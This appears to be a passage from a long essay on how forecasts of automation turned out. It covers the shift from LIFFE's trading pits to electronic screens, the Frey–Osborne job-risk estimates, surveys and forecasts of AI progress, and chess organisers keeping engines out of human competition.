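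Globex opened in 1992 and traded fewer than 25,000 contracts on most nights. A banker who had installed its terminals remembered them mainly for gathering dust. Low volume was almost inevitable, because traders want to be where other traders are, and the promise meant Globex could open only when most of them had gone home. The thin market at night was therefore poor evidence of how screens would do during the day.

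Other exchanges tried to reproduce the pit on a screen. LIFFE's after-hours trading system, started in 1989, had a display that imitated the floor. The Chicago Board of Trade planned a system called Aurora, in which each trader would appear as an icon, in only one pit at a time, and others would click on the person they wanted to deal with. The Board gave Aurora up because the networks of the time could not carry so much data. *Electronic futures markets versus floor trading* (1995), a paper on screen design, still recommended showing the market's participants. Globex showed only an anonymous list of prices and quantities and filled the earliest order first. Melamed preferred this partly because he was fighting groups of brokers whom he suspected of steering business to their friends.

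### The battle for the Bund

LIFFE began trading futures on the German government's ten-year bond, the Bund, in 1988. Germany had no futures exchange at the time because German law treated futures as gambling. Within two years the Bund was LIFFE's largest contract.

Seventeen German banks opened the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in January 1990, after the law changed. The banks were based in several cities and each wanted the exchange in its own, so they settled the argument by having no trading floor. They bought the software from a Swiss exchange and launched a Bund contract that November.

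Experienced observers expected DTB to fail, because a new exchange had almost never taken an active contract from an established one. A trader who moves alone to an empty market finds nobody to deal with. DTB's owners could solve this problem because they were large traders themselves. *Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010) reports that the leading German banks agreed in July 1991 to always stand ready to buy and sell Bunds on DTB, which raised its share to almost 20 per cent. In November they committed to specific volumes. DTB then held about 30 per cent for several years while its screens were mostly in Germany.

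LIFFE's members took this stalemate as evidence that open outcry would always win. Supporters of an alliance with the Chicago Board of Trade had proposed it as insurance for the Bund contract, but the board rejected it. Opponents said LIFFE should not share such a valuable contract because of an imaginary threat.

From 1997 DTB gave traders in London, New York and Chicago free terminals, a subsidy and lower fees. In July of that year the LIFFE board met for two days to decide whether to put most of the exchange's money into electronic trading or into the floor. The elected members split 10–10. The two outside directors and Hodson voted for electronic trading, making the result 13–10.

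The vote changed very little. Hodson says everyone at the meeting agreed that the time to begin the switch was "not yet", and he accepts part of the blame for the weak decision. In the same month the board told LIFFE's annual meeting that open outcry was "the fairest and most efficient" system and would remain the main one for the foreseeable future. Jörg Franke, a director of the German stock exchange, said he was pleased to hear it and that London would change in the end. *The end of Liffe as we know it* (Hulse, 1998) reports both statements. That article and others in The Independent give LIFFE's share of Bund trading over the following year.

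| Period | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1997 | About 70% | Hulse |
| January 1998 | 43.5% | Hulse |
| February 1998 | 39% | Hulse |
| March 1998 | About 30% | The Independent |
| April 1998 | 19% | The Independent |
| A typical day in July 1998 | 3% (8,000 contracts against 238,000) | Hulse |

In March DTB ran a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times that began, "Sorry Liffe, we did not want to become part of your problem", according to Euromoney. LIFFE announced that month that it would build an electronic system to run alongside the pits by the end of 1999. In April it turned down an offer from DTB, and its chairman, Jack Wigglesworth, said the German system lacked "the superior functionality we require". He may have been right about the system, which Hodson calls old and creaking, but it was still winning.

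One of Hodson's colleagues compared the board meetings of those months to "cats fighting in a bag". At least once the board nearly came out in favour of open outcry, "do or die". On 9 June 1998 the members voted by 98 per cent to adopt electronic trading as soon as possible. According to its preliminary results (LIFFE, 1999), the exchange set aside £81 million for the switch, which turned a profit of £17 million for 1998 into a loss of £64 million before tax.

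Hodson wonders whether a firm decision at Hanbury Manor would have kept Bund trading at LIFFE. In his most optimistic scenario, members could have started testing a screen for bonds in the second quarter of 1998. By then DTB had about four-fifths of the market, so the decision would probably have had to come at least a year earlier. He adds that LIFFE's new system was more advanced than DTB's partly because LIFFE had started later.

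### What moved the traders

Hodson's explanation is that DTB's terminals spread worldwide. While they were mostly in Germany, DTB's share could not grow much. Once they were in London, New York and Chicago, trading moved to them and liquidity followed. The pit then lost its main advantage, and the screen was faster, cheaper and more accurate.

Cantillon and Yin tested part of this account. They identified which of 518 trading groups belonged to LIFFE, DTB, both or neither in each month from 1990 to 1999, and collected the two exchanges' fees, trading volumes and products. They used these data to estimate what made a group join or leave, then recalculated how the decade would have gone, changing one circumstance at a time.

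| Change to what happened | Effect on DTB |
|---|---|
| Regulators never make access from abroad easier | Barely fewer members |
| DTB never charges its joining fee of up to 102,000 marks | Half of all memberships at least a year and a half earlier |
| No firm may belong to both exchanges | Half of all memberships almost four years earlier |

Cantillon and Yin were surprised to find that double membership helped LIFFE more than DTB. Economists usually expect a newcomer to gain when customers can try it without leaving the established firm. Double membership did help DTB recruit, but LIFFE gained more because firms that joined DTB could keep their place in London. LIFFE's members thus had several extra years in which their exchange looked secure.

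The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Cantillon and Yin's first calculation concerns legal permission to trade from abroad, not having a terminal. French and Dutch traders got easier access in 1994, the rest of the European Union in January 1996 and Americans in February 1996, but LIFFE still had about 70 per cent of the market in the summer of 1997. The joining fee lasted until December 1997, and DTB began giving away terminals that year. The large effect of the joining fee suggests that start-up costs mattered more than permission, which fits Hodson's emphasis on free equipment.

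Cantillon and Yin explain who joined but say they do not explain when trading moved, and their paper is an unfinished draft. Hodson's account fits the dates better, though it rests on a single case and on the memory of someone who had been in charge.

Their estimates also show how quickly the pit's advantage disappeared. In January 1997 a typical firm would have wanted DTB to charge 0.71 marks less per contract to make up for its thinner market. DTB's fee averaged 0.52 marks over the decade, so DTB could not have closed that gap even by charging nothing. By January 1998 a discount of 0.04 marks would have been enough. A year later the same firm would have paid DTB 3.30 marks extra.

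DTB could grow despite its thin market because firms joined mostly for reasons other than trading Bunds. Only 10 to 17 per cent of the benefit of membership came from trading them. The rest came from things like the other products on offer, and a firm that joined for those could trade Bunds as well. Of the 331 groups that joined DTB during the decade, 245 did not belong to LIFFE at the time. LIFFE members who judged DTB by whether their colleagues would leave the floor therefore overlooked most of the firms joining it.

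### Members as owners

A share in LIFFE carried the right to trade on the floor, so its price reflected what people expected that right to earn. By August 1998 the shares had lost up to 75 per cent of their value. If buyers discount future income at 10 per cent a year, they will pay ten times the yearly amount for a fixed income they expect to last for ever. A 75 per cent fall cuts that to two and a half times, the price of about three years of income. This is only a rough conversion, since yearly earnings were falling too. The fall was also a late forecast, because trading in Bund futures had already left LIFFE.

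In the late 1990s the Chicago Board of Trade paid $180 million for a new trading floor, the largest in the world, and the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) paid $228 million for its own. Members would hardly have spent that much if they had expected the pits to close within ten years.

Many people blamed member ownership for the delay. The Independent's *Liffe will have to change quickly* (1998) accused the locals of "behaving like modern luddites" and called for a stock market flotation. Hodson took the same view, adding that members showed no loyalty to the exchange they owned once they could make money elsewhere. DTB had offered them a free six-month trial in April 1998. Werner Siebert, chairman of the German stock exchange, would not say how many had accepted, but called it "our cheapest acquisition of members".

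A local could sensibly vote to keep the pit, where he had an advantage, and also open an account in Frankfurt in case the vote made no difference. If enough members did both, they would keep the floor open but take away its business.

Member ownership delayed change but did not prevent it. In January 1999, while they still owned the exchange, the Merc's members voted to let all its futures trade on Globex during the day because they had seen what had happened to LIFFE. DTB also belonged to banks that traded on it, although its other members had no vote. LIFFE gave up member ownership in 1999 and the Merc in 2000. An article from the Cato Institute argued that new trading technologies needed new forms of organisation and governance. That is plausible, but most exchanges changed both their ownership and their technology within a few years, so the effects are hard to separate.

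### Chicago and New York

The Merc first broke the old promise during daytime trading in 1997. The Board of Trade was about to win the right to trade futures on the Dow Jones share index, and Melamed's group responded by designing a contract for small investors. The E-Mini, based on the S&P 500 index, was worth only about $50,000, and the group proposed trading it on Globex while the pits were open. Many floor members said that this violated the 1987 vote. Melamed answered that the E-Mini was a different contract from the one in the pit, and the Merc's lawyer agreed. Melamed, who had needed a bodyguard during his earlier fight with the broker groups, began receiving death threats again.

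Once the pit contract was halved in size, five E-Minis were worth the same as one pit contract, so anyone who saw the two prices diverge could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. The Merc put more than a hundred Globex terminals on a stand overlooking the S&P pit. Traders worked in pairs, one at a terminal and one on the steps, and called the trade "the bigs and the littles". The electronic contract could now draw on the pit's liquidity, which solved the problem that had left Globex empty at night. E-Mini trading soon began to overtake pit trading.

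Even so, traders in the Merc's biggest pit, which handled interest-rate futures called Eurodollars, ignored the 1999 vote. They moved only when faced with a visible threat. In 2003 Eurex, formed when DTB merged with its Swiss neighbour, announced that it would open in Chicago. It gave traders free coffee and lit the top of the Sears Tower in its colours. LIFFE, by then fully electronic, said it would offer its own Eurodollar contract. The Merc's managers threatened to close the pit unless at least a quarter of Eurodollar trading moved to Globex, and trading then moved faster than they had expected.

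NYMEX still had not reached the same conclusion in 2005 and 2006, when it opened trading floors in Dublin and London and planned others in Singapore and Dubai. Its own electronic system was weak. In February 2006 an electronic rival, the Intercontinental Exchange, listed a copy of NYMEX's crude oil contract and took 30 per cent of the market within months. NYMEX quickly arranged to trade on Globex. Gorham notes that the rival may not have wanted to drive NYMEX out of the market, because the copied contract was settled using NYMEX's price. The Merc's parent company bought NYMEX two years later.

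The New York Stock Exchange is the best test of whether a floor did something that screens could not. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) reports that people on the floor took part in more than half of the exchange's trading volume in early 1999 and less than 10 per cent by mid-2007. The exchange introduced its Hybrid Market between October 2006 and January 2007. Before then, computers automatically filled only orders that named a price and were for 1,099 shares or fewer. Hybrid raised the limit to a million shares and made automatic trading the normal method.

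The exchange introduced the change at different times for different shares. Hendershott and Moulton compared 500 of them with 500 similar shares on Nasdaq, an electronic market. From the month before the change to the month after, the proportion of trading done on the floor fell from 15 to 11 per cent. Computers filled orders faster, but trading costs and short-lived price swings increased. Both were still higher relative to Nasdaq when the data ended in May 2007.

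Hendershott and Moulton's explanation is close to what floor members had always said. People who deal with each other every day can punish anyone who uses private information to take advantage of them, for instance by giving him worse prices next time. They therefore co-operate, and customers get better prices. Traders who cannot identify each other on a screen cannot punish each other this way.

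The floor members' argument thus had merit, but it did not save their jobs. Speed mattered to professional investors, who often buy one share and sell another at the same moment or break a large order into many small ones. Regulators had also decided to protect an exchange's best prices from being bypassed only if the exchange filled orders automatically. Trading costs in general had been falling for years while the floor shrank, so the increase due to Hybrid was small compared with the earlier decline.

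Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800* reports that the exchange had 1,366 brokers with seats just before it became a public company. Over five years, the specialists, who each managed trading in particular shares, went from taking part in one trade in seven to one in thirty. Duncan Niederauer, president of the exchange's parent company, said he intended to keep a floor and that "there are certain things that computers can't do."

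### From the pit to the algorithm

When Bund trading left LIFFE, a successful trader there who worked for a bank or broker could earn £150,000 a year before bonuses, often without much formal education. One predicted to Hulse that a quarter of the floor would trade on computers, a quarter would go back to driving cabs, a quarter would be out of work and a quarter would retire. Pit traders were good at reading a crowd and reacting to orders, but many knew little about the bonds themselves, and a LIFFE insider said they "could be trading sausages".

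Traders in the London cocoa and coffee markets feared that locals would not use screens, according to FWi's *LIFFE decision on electronic trading this year* (1998). But Hodson says growing numbers of LIFFE's locals found they could earn a good living on DTB's screens, although they had to take larger positions and hold them for longer. David Kyte, once an outspoken defender of the pits, said, "Trade will be by mouse, not mouth." He left LIFFE's board in March 1998 because it was moving too slowly, and learned to trade on a screen.

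A few people from Chicago's trading floors did extremely well. Two of the Merc's pit traders founded Jump Trading in 1999, and a Merc broker and an options trader founded Getco the same year. Both firms started with the bigs and the littles, where the fastest trader took the profit. At least two firms reprogrammed computer-game joysticks so that their traders could send orders faster than with a keyboard. Firms then replaced the traders with programs that read the data meant for a Globex screen and sent back the equivalent of keystrokes. Getco later handled as much as a fifth of all trading in some leading American shares.

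The programs took over the locals' trade of buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one, many times a day. CME Group (2012), the Merc's parent company, called those who do this by machine "cyber locals". A local who had moved from the pit to a screen in 1998 soon faced programs that did his new job too. Exchange members had feared that brokers would lose their commissions to screen trading. They said much less about computers doing the trading, and MacKenzie found that all the early designers of electronic exchanges had assumed a person would type in the orders.

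Algorithms supply liquidity in normal times, but they can withdraw it quickly. On 6 May 2010 an investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts. American share prices fell by more than 5 per cent in five minutes, then recovered almost entirely within about twenty minutes. Many trading programs had reached their risk limits or been switched off by their owners, leaving almost no orders for some shares. Accenture, a consulting company, briefly traded at one cent, down from about $40. LIFFE's members had believed that a market needs people standing ready to trade, and that day suggests that it needs participants, whether people or programs, that stay in the market.

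Around 50,000 people had jobs directly connected with Chicago's trading floors at the end of the 1990s. MacKenzie's interviews cannot show what happened to most of them, because 13 of his 33 Chicago interviewees had founded or worked for automated trading firms. One former trader told him about a partner who could not accept the change and kept spending his days on the steps of a nearly empty pit.

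## Why the forecasts went wrong

LIFFE's members wrongly thought that a screen could not hold a liquid market and that their own votes would decide whether screens took over. Hinton was partly right about what machines would learn to read but wrong about how much work that would leave for radiologists. Predicting whether a machine will replace people requires forecasts of how skilled the machine will be, what a person will still add, how much demand there will be, and who will decide. Each side did better on some of these forecasts than on others.

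### Who came closer

In the table, insiders are people who earned their living by the old method, and outsiders are everyone else, including the engineers who built the machines. Each entry names the side whose forecasts came closer to what had happened by late 2026.

| | Chess | Radiology | Translation | Trading floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's skill | Outsiders, though mostly too early | Outsiders on single findings, insiders on the whole scan | Sceptics until 2016, optimists since | Outsiders |
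| What a person adds | Insiders until about 2014, outsiders since | Undecided | Insiders on difficult texts, outsiders on routine ones | Insiders, but customers left anyway |
| Demand | Insiders | Insiders | Neither | Hardly disputed |
| Who decides | Both | Insiders | Outsiders | Outsiders |

Outsiders best predicted the machines' skill, while insiders best predicted demand. Reinfeld and Botvinnik expected people to keep watching chess, and radiologists expected hospitals to keep hiring. That is roughly what one would expect, because engineers know how fast a program is improving and professionals know what their customers come for. The exchange members, however, misjudged their own customers, who moved to Frankfurt's screens once the terminals were free.

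Some of these marks are due in large part to luck. Langlotz's reply to Hinton was about which radiologists would keep their jobs, not how many scans doctors would order, and the Royal College of Radiologists attributes the growth in scans mostly to factors unrelated to AI. Simon and Newell, however, deserve full credit for noting in their 1957 forecast that the rules might bar computers from competition.

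In translation it is hard to say who the insiders were. Dostert, the great optimist of 1954, had been an interpreter. Bar-Hillel, the sceptic with the best argument, worked on machine translation and did not translate for a living. He also saw that many customers would accept less than high quality, and so clients came to decide whether to use machine translation without asking translators.

### Five explanations

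Self-interest is the obvious explanation, and it fits the exchanges best. A LIFFE member who voted for the pit was defending a share whose value came from the right to trade there. But the members also seem to have believed what they said. The Chicago Board of Trade and NYMEX together spent over $400 million on new floors, which they probably would not have done if they had expected floor trading to end.

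Self-interest doesn't separate the people who were wrong from those who were right. Radiologists had as much to lose as floor traders, and they have been right for ten years. Sarkar and Tozzi had no stake in the trading pits, yet they still preferred open outcry for very active contracts in January 1998, when LIFFE's share of Bund trading had already fallen below half. Translators had an interest in believing themselves irreplaceable, yet 77 per cent of those who answered the Society of Authors' survey expected to lose income. The people who built the machines had interests too, and Dostert's exaggerations helped to bring in CIA funding.

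Many sceptics assumed that the machine's weaknesses would last. Kasparov did this ten months before Deep Thought beat Larsen. LIFFE's chairman was still complaining about the German system's functions in April 1998, when it had about four-fifths of the market. This explanation doesn't fit Bar-Hillel, who argued from what a good translation requires but was wrong about where a machine could get it. It also doesn't fit Hinton or Simon, who wrongly expected the remaining weaknesses to disappear quickly.

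Radiologists who pointed to present weaknesses were also right about them. A program that looks for one disease, or mistakes surgical staples for bleeding, will not replace a radiologist next year. But a weakness is evidence about the next twenty years only if there is reason to think it will last that long. Hsu and colleagues had reason to expect Deep Thought's weaknesses to fade, because faster chips would let it look further ahead.

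Hinton also assumed that a machine able to do a job's main task would take over the job, as did Nigel Short when he joked about a second career. But reading scans was only about half of a radiologist's work, and chess spectators turned out to be paying for something other than the best possible play. The same assumption would have been correct for floor traders, because nobody would pay for skill at catching a broker's eye once a computer matched buyers with sellers. It is also fairly accurate for a freelance translator of manuals, who sells little apart from the translation. The assumption is wrong only where somebody will pay for the rest of the job.

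People have since made the opposite mistake. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, a piece for the conservative site Townhall, takes Hinton's error about radiologists as a sign that AI raises productivity "without eliminating jobs". Evidence from one profession cannot support that claim, and the translators who have lost clients are evidence against it.

A long quiet period reassured translators and traders. In 2001 Hutchins had "no doubt" that computers were aids to translators, after half a century in which they had been little else. LIFFE's members were similarly reassured by the years when DTB's market share was stuck at about 30 per cent. Levy, the chess player, became more nervous as the quiet years passed because he tracked how well the programs were playing. After winning his bet in 1978, he would not renew it for another ten years.

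Years without major job losses are weaker evidence that a profession is safe than they seem. Suppose a pessimist thinks a profession has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing most of its work to a machine, and an optimist thinks the chance is 2 per cent. The chance of ten years without such a loss is 35 per cent if the pessimist is right (0.9 to the tenth power) and 82 per cent if the optimist is right (0.98 to the tenth power). After those ten years, someone who began undecided between them should favour the optimist, but only by about 70 to 30. The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, whereas at LIFFE it jumped in 1997, when DTB began giving away terminals in London. The same arithmetic applies to radiologists, who are now ten years past Hinton's forecast.

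The last explanation, that members made the decision instead of customers, fits only the exchanges. Even there, ownership by members did harm mainly when the members also had an interest in the pit. DTB also belonged to firms that traded on it, but those banks had no trading floor to protect, and customers in London could take their orders to Frankfurt. In chess, the players' own federations keep engines out, and this has worked because the public seems content with it. Spectators who want stronger moves can likewise watch engines play each other, but they still buy tickets to see people. In American radiology, regulators, insurers and Medicare make the decision, and translators never had a vote.

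### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

Four well-known cases cannot show how forecasts of displacement usually turn out. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, who later measured the effect of Google Translate, and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne made a forecast for the whole American economy. They put 47 per cent of jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, took their method apart. It had four steps:

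1. Frey, Osborne and a group of machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing ones they felt sure about. They labelled 37 as automatable.
2. The two researchers picked nine characteristics from O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, to stand for three obstacles to automation. Manual dexterity stood for skill with the hands, for example, originality for creativity and persuasion for social intelligence.
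3. A statistical model learned how the nine characteristics went with the 70 labels, and then gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They counted everyone working in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as being at high risk.

The 47 per cent estimate depends heavily on the cut-off in the last step. When Coelli and Borland repeated the count, they found 64 per cent of workers at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 per cent with 0.7, 31 per cent with 0.9 and 17 per cent with 0.95. The method provides no way to tell which cut-off is correct.

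The results of Frey and Osborne's model depend heavily on its labels, because the model can only extend the experts' opinions on 70 occupations to the rest. The experts labelled accountants and auditors as automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and advising on accounting systems. They were also asked to assume that plenty of data would be available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. The model gave higher probabilities of automation to occupations that need more manual dexterity, although Frey and Osborne had treated dexterity as an obstacle to automation. Finally, their method assumed that all workers in an occupation would lose their jobs together, so it inferred job losses from the automation of tasks, as Hinton had.

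Frey's *Automation and the future of work* compares the figure with two later estimates. Researchers in Mannheim found only 9 per cent of jobs exposed, while the OECD found 14 per cent, with another 32 per cent facing a 50 to 70 per cent risk. The Mannheim researchers used reports from individual workers, who may do different tasks under the same job title, but Coelli and Borland think the lower Mannheim figure comes mainly from data that lumped occupations into 39 broad groups and so blurred the differences between them.

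Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," but their ratings can still be tested by whether the occupations they thought vulnerable did worse than others. From 2013 to 2018, employment in their high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 per cent, against 10.9 per cent in the rest, and the gap could be due to chance. Coelli and Borland got a clearer result using the full range of probabilities. Employment in an occupation rated certain to be automated grew 6.6 percentage points less than in one rated completely safe, but the ratings explained only about 2 per cent of the variation between occupations.

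Economists had long sorted jobs by whether they consist of routine tasks, which computers were already good at. This simpler method predicted job growth better than Frey and Osborne's probabilities. In those five years, routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent, while other groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether jobs were routine, the probabilities did not reliably improve the prediction. The number of personal care aides, whom Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk, rose from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

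*Oops* (2022), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that is generally friendly to new technology, reported a similar result over a longer period. Employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation rated most at risk, rose 16.4 per cent between 2013 and the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, rated the safest, fell 8.9 per cent. Across all occupations, the correlation between risk and job losses was 0.26, so the ratings predicted job losses only weakly.

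Neither check is final, because the forecast allowed up to twenty years, until 2033, and both checks end before ChatGPT's release. A check on American translators over the same years would also have looked reassuring.

Evidence that a forecast is wrong can arrive late, as it did with the official projection of translators' jobs. By 2023 the occupation had achieved five-sixths of the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for 2016 to 2026, and the projection looked safe. By 2025 less than half of that growth remained. A single occupation is a poor test of the bureau's record, but this projection went wrong after 2023, and earlier employment figures showed no sign that it would.

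### Experts on their own jobs

Frey and Osborne had relied on a small group of experts. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked which of the same 70 occupations were at risk, surveying 301 experts in AI and robotics and 473 readers of a news article about a program that had beaten top poker players. On average, the robotics experts thought 29 of the occupations were at risk, the AI experts 31, and the readers 36.5, close to the 37 in the original study. The readers gave machines an even chance of matching a typical person at most human professions by 2039, while both groups of experts put that point in the 2060s. Walsh concluded that the public might need to lower its expectations.

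Knowing more about the machines had made people more cautious, as it had Ken Thompson about chess in 1982. Another survey suggests that the experts were especially cautious about themselves. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do various jobs better and more cheaply than people. Their answers differed by where they had studied as undergraduates.

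| Years from 2016 to an even chance | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Shop assistant | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

All three groups expected their own job to outlast the surgeon's by at least 34 years. As a group, the researchers educated in Asia even expected AI researchers' jobs to last five years beyond the date when machines could do every occupation, which is impossible.

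Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers similar questions in 2023. Some had to name one of the last occupations machines would master. They named computing and mathematical jobs, the category that includes their own, most often (91 mentions), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56) and management (49).

People can expect their own job to be automated later than others without being vain. Research is harder to automate than driving a truck, and people know the difficulties of their own work better than those of a surgeon's. But this uneven knowledge makes their forecasts unreliable, because they see obstacles mostly in the job they know. For that reason alone, we should expect a radiologist to predict a later date for automating radiology than an AI researcher would, whatever their motives.

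The 2023 survey also produced very different dates for tasks and occupations. Researchers asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave an even chance by 2047, while those asked the same about every occupation gave 2116. The two dates should be close because an occupation consists of tasks, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, but they suggest that some people may have counted physical work as part of an occupation but not as a task, or may have considered when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question told them not to.

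Even the wording of the question changes the forecast. In a 2023 survey, half of the researchers estimated the chance that machines could do every task by a given year, and the other half estimated the year when that chance would reach a given level. The first version put the 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, adds that researchers who are optimistic about the field may be more likely to be in these surveys.

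### Forecasts of AI itself

Simon, Dostert and Hinton expected automation too early, but in the past two years nearly everyone has expected AI progress too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting political events, were the furthest behind, along with the public. AI researchers also underestimated progress, but by less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took between six and eighteen.

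Many of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Todd belongs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. The panel forecast the length of the longest software task that a model could complete four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
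|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
| Longest software task | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
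| AI solves a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | Hundreds solved by October 2026, apparently including one of the famous Millennium Prize problems | Todd |
| GDP and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet | Todd |

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that a panel including some of the best-informed people in the field gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

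Todd gives two reasons why he underestimated progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly slow down again. He also misread the scale on which test scores improve. Going from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20, because both double the score, but a forecaster who thinks in percentage points expects a score of 10 to rise only to 12. Hsu and colleagues avoided that mistake in 1990 by measuring gains in speed as multiples.

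These scores deserve some caution because Todd marked his own forecasts, some of them informal, and chose which measures to include. A forecaster may also do better on tests with clear scores than on less definite claims. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks high-profile predictions, covered five that had come due by September. The one success was a prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions are too few to give a success rate, but they succeeded and failed on the same kinds of claims as Todd's.

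The forecast about GDP and employment was the exception. Forecasters who expected advances in mathematics to take years longer than they did were right that most of the economy would carry on much as before. They were right about employment partly because they underestimated the machines, so their accuracy may be partly luck. The result also suggests that what a machine can do and how many people it displaces can change at very different rates.

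### From capability to jobs

A machine doesn't have to match experts to take their work. DTB's electronic system was outdated, but it still took trading in Bund futures from LIFFE. Years before neural translation, free programs translated web pages for people who did not care about style. Experts can also keep working after machines surpass them. Chess engines passed the best players two decades ago, and the championship goes on. Most survey questions are about when a machine will be as good as a person, but jobs might go before or after that date.

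The panel defined artificial general intelligence as a system that beats 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and put the date at 2050 if so. Superforecasters put it at 2047. But a system that cost five times as much as a translator would meet the definition, and few clients would choose it over a human translator. The definition also leaves out up to a tenth of the tasks, and the accounting clerks Autor and Thompson studied earned more because automation left them the difficult part of the job.

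Even a confident forecast of a machine's skill gives only a weak forecast of job losses once the other three questions are taken into account. Suppose somebody in 2016 was 90 per cent sure that machines would soon read scans better than radiologists. They also saw a 60 per cent chance that a radiologist would then add nothing, a 50 per cent chance that growth in scans would fail to make up for the lost work, and a 60 per cent chance that regulators and insurers would let machines work alone. If each chance assumes that the earlier events have happened, the chance of the job going is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who concludes that the job will go because the machine will be better is treating the last three as certain.

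The chances change over time and tend to rise together. When a program makes fewer mistakes, people have less to correct, and insurers and regulators become more willing to allow it. Over twenty years the 16 per cent could become much larger without anybody changing their mind about the machine's skill. The 16 per cent is also the chance that machines replace radiologists outright. Radiologists could lose hours well before that, as the second readers of mammograms did in the MASAI trial.

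A forecast of capability therefore predicts a job's future best when we already know who decides whether to use the machine, what else the worker does, and how much demand is growing. Agencies already decide whether a subtitler's next job goes to a machine first, the subtitler does little for them except translate, and the volume of paid work has not grown enough to make up for faster drafts. For that subtitler, a forecast that machines will soon subtitle as well as a person is nearly a forecast of losing the work. A radiologist can infer much less from a similar forecast about reading scans, because those other factors are less settled.

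Forecasters disagree most about how long AI researchers' own job will last. In 2016, AI researchers expected it to last until about 2100 at the earliest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define that as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without the AI. Because this definition depends on what the employer would choose, the forecast is about a job as well as a skill.

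## What institutions did in response

Chess federations, medical schools and translators' associations had to act before anyone knew which forecasts were right. The federations kept machines out of competition, the medical schools kept training radiologists, and the associations tried to get limits on AI written into contracts and law. Dockworkers on the American West Coast had faced the same choice in 1960 and gave up their right to resist machines in return for cash and pensions.

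### Human-only chess

Kasparov recalled in 2010 that after Deep Blue won in 1997, there were "many doomsday scenarios" about people losing interest in chess. They did not come true. Edmonds reports that the website Chess.com alone counted 14 million page views for the 2016 title match between Magnus Carlsen and Sergey Karjakin. The $2.5 million fund for the 2026 match shows that sponsors will still pay for a human champion, but it is weak evidence about the income of professionals who live on small tournaments and lessons.

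To keep chess a contest between humans, organisers banned phones and stopped adjourning games overnight. In Bobby Fischer's day, players stopped after five hours, and their assistants helped them analyse the position before they resumed. An engine would now find the best continuation as soon as the players left the hall, so organisers make them finish in one day, even if that takes eight hours.

Officials can search players, but they also need a way to detect help that a search misses. One approach uses a statistical model like Kenneth Regan's to estimate how often a player of a given strength should choose the engine's favourite move. Suppose the estimate is half the time, and a player does so on 65 of 100 moves. If the moves were independent, an honest player would match the engine at least that often in about one of every 570 samples. That result is suspicious for a player whom an opponent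 has already accused, but in a tournament with 570 entrants, officials should expect about one honest player to reach it by chance. The method is also poor at detecting a player who looks up a single move per game, since that would barely change the count.

Outside competition, chess players adopted engines without restriction, and young players gained most. Kasparov points out that a child can now have a top-level opponent at home, even in a country with few coaches. Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at fifteen, and his record stood until 1991. By 2010 players had broken the record twenty more times, and Karjakin had earned the title at twelve. Engines were a tool for these players but partly a competitor to the professional trainers whom talented children used to need from an early age.

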